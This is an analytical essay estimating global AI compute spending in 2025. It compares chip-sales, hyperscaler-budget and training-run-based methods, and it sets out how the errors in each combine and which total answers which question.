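Epoch AI's quarterly sales table, with the missing months filled in and Amazon's count corrected, comes to about 7.4 gigawatts of rated chip power for 2025. The usual overheads for servers and other IT equipment raise that to about 13 gigawatts. The chips cost $190 billion and everything else costs $20.3 billion per gigawatt in Epoch AI's model, so the full cost is about $450 billion ($190 billion + 13 × $20.3 billion). Bernstein's costs for the same items give about $500 billion.

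According to Wccftech, the consultant Paul Kedrosky used a quicker method during 2025. He doubled Nvidia's data centre revenue, then running at $156 billion a year, on the assumption that Nvidia received half of all AI capital spending in the United States. That gave $312 billion. With Nvidia's revenue for the full year, about $195 billion, the same method gives $390 billion. The method treats Nvidia's worldwide sales as American, but the 50% share it assumes is not far from the 43% that a $450 billion total implies.

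### Against the buyers' budgets

The hyperscalers bought about 60% of Nvidia's hardware, most of AMD's AI chips, and all the chips that Google and Amazon had made for themselves. That is roughly $113 billion of chips needing 8.4 gigawatts of IT power. By the formula above, their full cost was about $280 billion.

The budgets should show the same amount once non-AI spending is removed. The earlier estimate of a 57% AI share, which excludes Amazon's warehouses and other retail spending, gives $215 billion for the four largest companies, or about $250 billion with Oracle. But the 57% came from Nvidia's sales, so these totals aren't independent confirmation.

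Two rough alternatives don't depend on Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* covers early 2023 to the end of 2025. If spending unrelated to AI had stayed at its early-2023 level, it would have made up a quarter of the total by the end of 2025 and about 30% over the whole of 2025, leaving 70%, or about $315 billion, for AI. This is probably too high, since the companies' other businesses grew too, although some spending in early 2023 was already for AI.

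The other comes from MTN Consulting's *Webscale Market Tracker, 2Q25*, which found that 61% of capital expenditure in the year to mid-2025 went to technical infrastructure, such as servers, networks, power and cooling. Applied to the five hyperscalers' capital expenditure, that share gives $275 billion. The category includes ordinary servers, which makes the figure too high, but seems to leave out buildings, which would make it too low. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* (2025) says data centres take the "vast majority" of capital expenditure, but it doesn't separate AI data centres from the rest.

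Estimates of 2025 spending based on budgets range from $250 billion to $315 billion, and the estimate based on chips is $280 billion. The two methods agree about as well as anyone could expect, given how little the companies disclose.

The $451 billion figure is larger than the $190 billion figure mostly because it includes servers, buildings and spending outside AI.

Timing explains part of the remaining difference, because companies start paying for a building long before the chips arrive. At the sites in Epoch AI's hub, construction took between 1 and 3.6 years to reach a gigawatt. The formula assigns $156 billion to 2025 for the facilities that house that year's chips. If companies paid for those facilities six months before buying the chips, and spending was growing 70% a year, they spent about 30% more than that on construction in 2025, because they were also paying for some of the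 2026 buildings. That adds $47 billion to the $450 billion. If they paid a full year ahead, it adds about $110 billion instead.

Unsold chips are another timing issue. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia held $21 billion of inventory at the end of 2025. The production of that hardware had already been paid for, but it was not yet counted in Nvidia's sales or its customers' budgets.

The US national accounts offer a looser check. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking at 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, up from 0.7% before the boom. That is about $450 billion a year, and the increase accounts for about $220 billion of it. If the United States received 72% of the 2025 world total of $450 billion, in line with its share of AI compute, it received about $325 billion, which is between those two US figures.

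Adding up the compute in individual data centres may soon provide a better test. The first version of Epoch AI's data centre hub covered 13 sites with about 15% of the world's AI compute. By September 2026 it covered 86 sites with an estimated 44%, so estimating the world total would mean multiplying the hub's total by about two instead of seven.

### The laboratories' share of the world's compute

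An estimate that starts from training runs depends on how much of the world's compute belongs to the laboratories that carry them out. The median estimates for OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI add up to 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025. If the errors in the five estimates are independent, the 90% range for the total is roughly 5 million to 7.3 million. The true range should be somewhat wider, because the estimates share assumptions about installation delays and the mix of chips.

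| | Five laboratories | World, by installation delay | Laboratories' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2024 | 1.5 million | 4.8 million (one quarter), 3.4 million (two) | 31% or 43% |
| End of 2025 | 6.1 million | 16 million (one quarter), 12 million (two) | 38% or 51% |
| Average over 2025 | 3.3 million | 9.3 million (one quarter), 6.8 million (two) | 35% or 48% |

The table supports Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably had less than half at the end of the year, unless chips typically took two quarters to install. Counting the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models would add about three percentage points.

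Epoch AI doesn't try to fully break down the rest, but suggests it probably goes to smaller developers of language models, companies running openly released models, and AI for images, sound, biology and recommendations.

The laboratories' share was growing, so the average share is the right one to use for a year's spending. A round figure of 40% falls between the shares calculated with the two delays.

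### Upward from one training run

The complete chain multiplies the cost of the largest run by the ratio of all training to that run, then divides by two shares:

yearly cost = largest run × (all final runs ÷ largest run) ÷ final runs' share of laboratory compute ÷ laboratories' share of world compute

| Step | Factor | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Renting the chips for Grok 4, the largest known run of 2025 | | $0.7 billion |
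| All final training runs | × 5 | $3.5 billion |
| All compute used by the laboratories | ÷ 7% | $50 billion |
| All AI compute in the world | ÷ 40% | $125 billion |

The multiplier of five already includes runs by developers outside the five laboratories, so the last step counts those developers twice. If they account for a fifth of the training, the result is 25% too high, which is a small error compared with the others.

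The least reliable figure is the 7%, which comes from OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the company's final runs cost the same half a billion dollars in 2025, their share fell to 3% of its cloud bill. The accounts of MiniMax and Z.ai imply higher shares, about 18% and 12%, once inference is included. The laboratories' compute comes to $117 billion with a 3% share and $19 billion with an 18% share. The multiplier is almost as unreliable, since recent precedents range from two to eight.

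The $50 billion figure can be checked without either of them. OpenAI's $16.3 billion cloud bill works out to about $2.10 per H100e-hour for its average fleet over the year. Epoch AI cites a report that Anthropic spent $6.8 billion, which works out to about $1.40 per H100e-hour. At those prices, an average of 3.3 million H100e would have cost the five laboratories between $40 billion and $60 billion.

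The chain therefore gets the laboratories' compute about right, and the check makes a 3% share for the whole group look unlikely unless the multiplier is also well below five. Anyone who knows the size of the laboratories' fleets can skip most of the chain and use only its last division. Another option is to leave out the laboratories and price the world's compute directly. At the same prices, the average of 6.8 million to 9.3 million H100e running worldwide cost about $85 billion to $170 billion.

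### Yearly use and yearly purchases

The chain gives $125 billion, well below the roughly $450 billion that the chips and data centres bought in 2025 cost, because it counts the price of one year's use rather than the full price of the equipment.

The difference is large because buyers pay most of the cost of computing before the computing happens. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a one-gigawatt data centre costs $0.9 billion a year to operate. Even with the purchase spread over the equipment's life, the yearly cost in Epoch AI's model is only 22% of the up-front price.

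Converting purchases into use requires estimating how much of the equipment was in service during the year. The table is calculated on the assumption that chips enter service one quarter after they are sold and that the 2025 ratio of full cost to chip cost, 2.37, holds in every year.

| Bought in | Full cost | Average share in service during 2025 | In service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 and 2023 | $125 billion | 100% | $125 billion |
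| 2024 | $260 billion | 96% | $250 billion |
| 2025 | $450 billion | 25% | $113 billion |
| Total | | | $488 billion |

On average, only a quarter of the 2025 purchases count, because chips bought in March were in use for much of the year while chips bought in November weren't in use at all. The yearly cost is 22% of $488 billion, or about $110 billion, which is 24% of the year's purchases. With no delay between purchase and use, the cost is about $133 billion, and with a delay of two quarters it is $88 billion.

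This ratio is well below the 45% in the earlier example of spending that grows 70% a year. That example counted a full year's cost for everything bought during the year. It also assumed steady growth, but the industry's purchases grew much faster than 70% in 2023 and 2024, so there are fewer old machines to pay for. The ratio will rise as growth slows. In an industry that had stopped growing, the yearly cost would exceed purchases because it also includes interest and electricity.

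Converting the chain's $125 billion back into purchases gives about $520 billion, 16% more than the $450 billion from chip sales. Some of the excess is probably the cloud companies' profit. If profit is a quarter of the rent, excluding it lowers the converted figure to $390 billion.

### How the errors combine

A difference of 16% makes the chain look far more accurate than it is. Suppose that each of its four factors could be half or twice the stated value. For n independent factors, each uncertain by a factor of f, the product is uncertain by

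f^√n

If four factors are each off by a factor of 2 and their errors are independent, the product is off by a factor of 2^√4, or 4. The square root appears because independent errors partly cancel, with some factors too high and others too low. If all the errors run in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of 2^4, or 16.

| | Yearly cost of use | Converted to purchases |
|---|---|---|
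| Central result | $125 billion | $520 billion |
| Independent errors | $31–500 billion | $130 billion–$2.1 trillion |
| All errors in the same direction | $8 billion–$2 trillion | $33 billion–$8.3 trillion |

By itself, the chain can't distinguish an industry that buys $200 billion of equipment a year from one that buys $1 trillion. The laboratories' share of world compute, the chain's best-known link, is already known to within a factor of about 1.3, but using that in place of 2 narrows the combined uncertainty only from a factor of 4 to 3.4.

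Errors are rarely fully independent, and some cancel more than the formula assumes. An estimator who assumes too high a rental price overstates both the cost of Grok 4 and the share of OpenAI's cloud bill spent on final runs, and dividing one by the other removes the error. Secrecy can make errors compound, because if developers hide their largest runs and many of their smaller ones, both the first factor and the multiplier can be too low.

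Estimates built from chip sales are less sensitive to errors in their inputs because they add separate costs, while the chain multiplies its inputs together. The chips cost between $180 billion and $215 billion. If the other $264 billion for servers, networks and buildings is uncertain by 20%, the total still falls between about $400 billion and $510 billion. Even a 50% error in that $264 billion would change the total by less than 30%.

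### Which total answers which question

| What is counted, 2025 | Estimate | Plausible range | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $3.5 billion | $1–6 billion | What did it cost to train the year's models, without the experiments? |
| Compute used by the five laboratories | $50 billion | $35–65 billion | What did the leading developers' computing cost? |
| All AI compute in use | $120 billion | $85–170 billion | What did a year of the world's AI computing cost? |
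| New AI chips | $190 billion | $180–215 billion | How much did buyers pay for AI chips? |
| New chips with servers, networks and buildings | $450 billion | $400–560 billion | How much capital went into AI computing? |
| All capital expenditure of the five hyperscalers | $451 billion | $450–500 billion | How much did the largest buyers invest in everything? |

The first three rows measure a year's use and the last three measure purchases. The upper limit of $560 billion allows for construction taking place a year ahead of the chips. The range for the hyperscalers comes more from differences in accounting definitions than from doubt about what they spent.

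The best estimate of the industry's AI compute purchases in 2025 is $190 billion if "compute" means chips and about $450 billion if it means working data centres. The second figure is almost identical to the five hyperscalers' total budget, but only by coincidence. Roughly $170 billion of their spending went to warehouses, ordinary servers and other things outside AI computing, and other buyers spent about the same amount on AI. News reports that called the hyperscalers' whole budget "AI spending" were therefore close to the right world total for 2025, even though they included non-AI spending and left out other buyers. If AI takes a growing share of the hyperscalers' budgets while other companies buy more of the world's chips, AI spending will exceed the hyperscalers' total budget.
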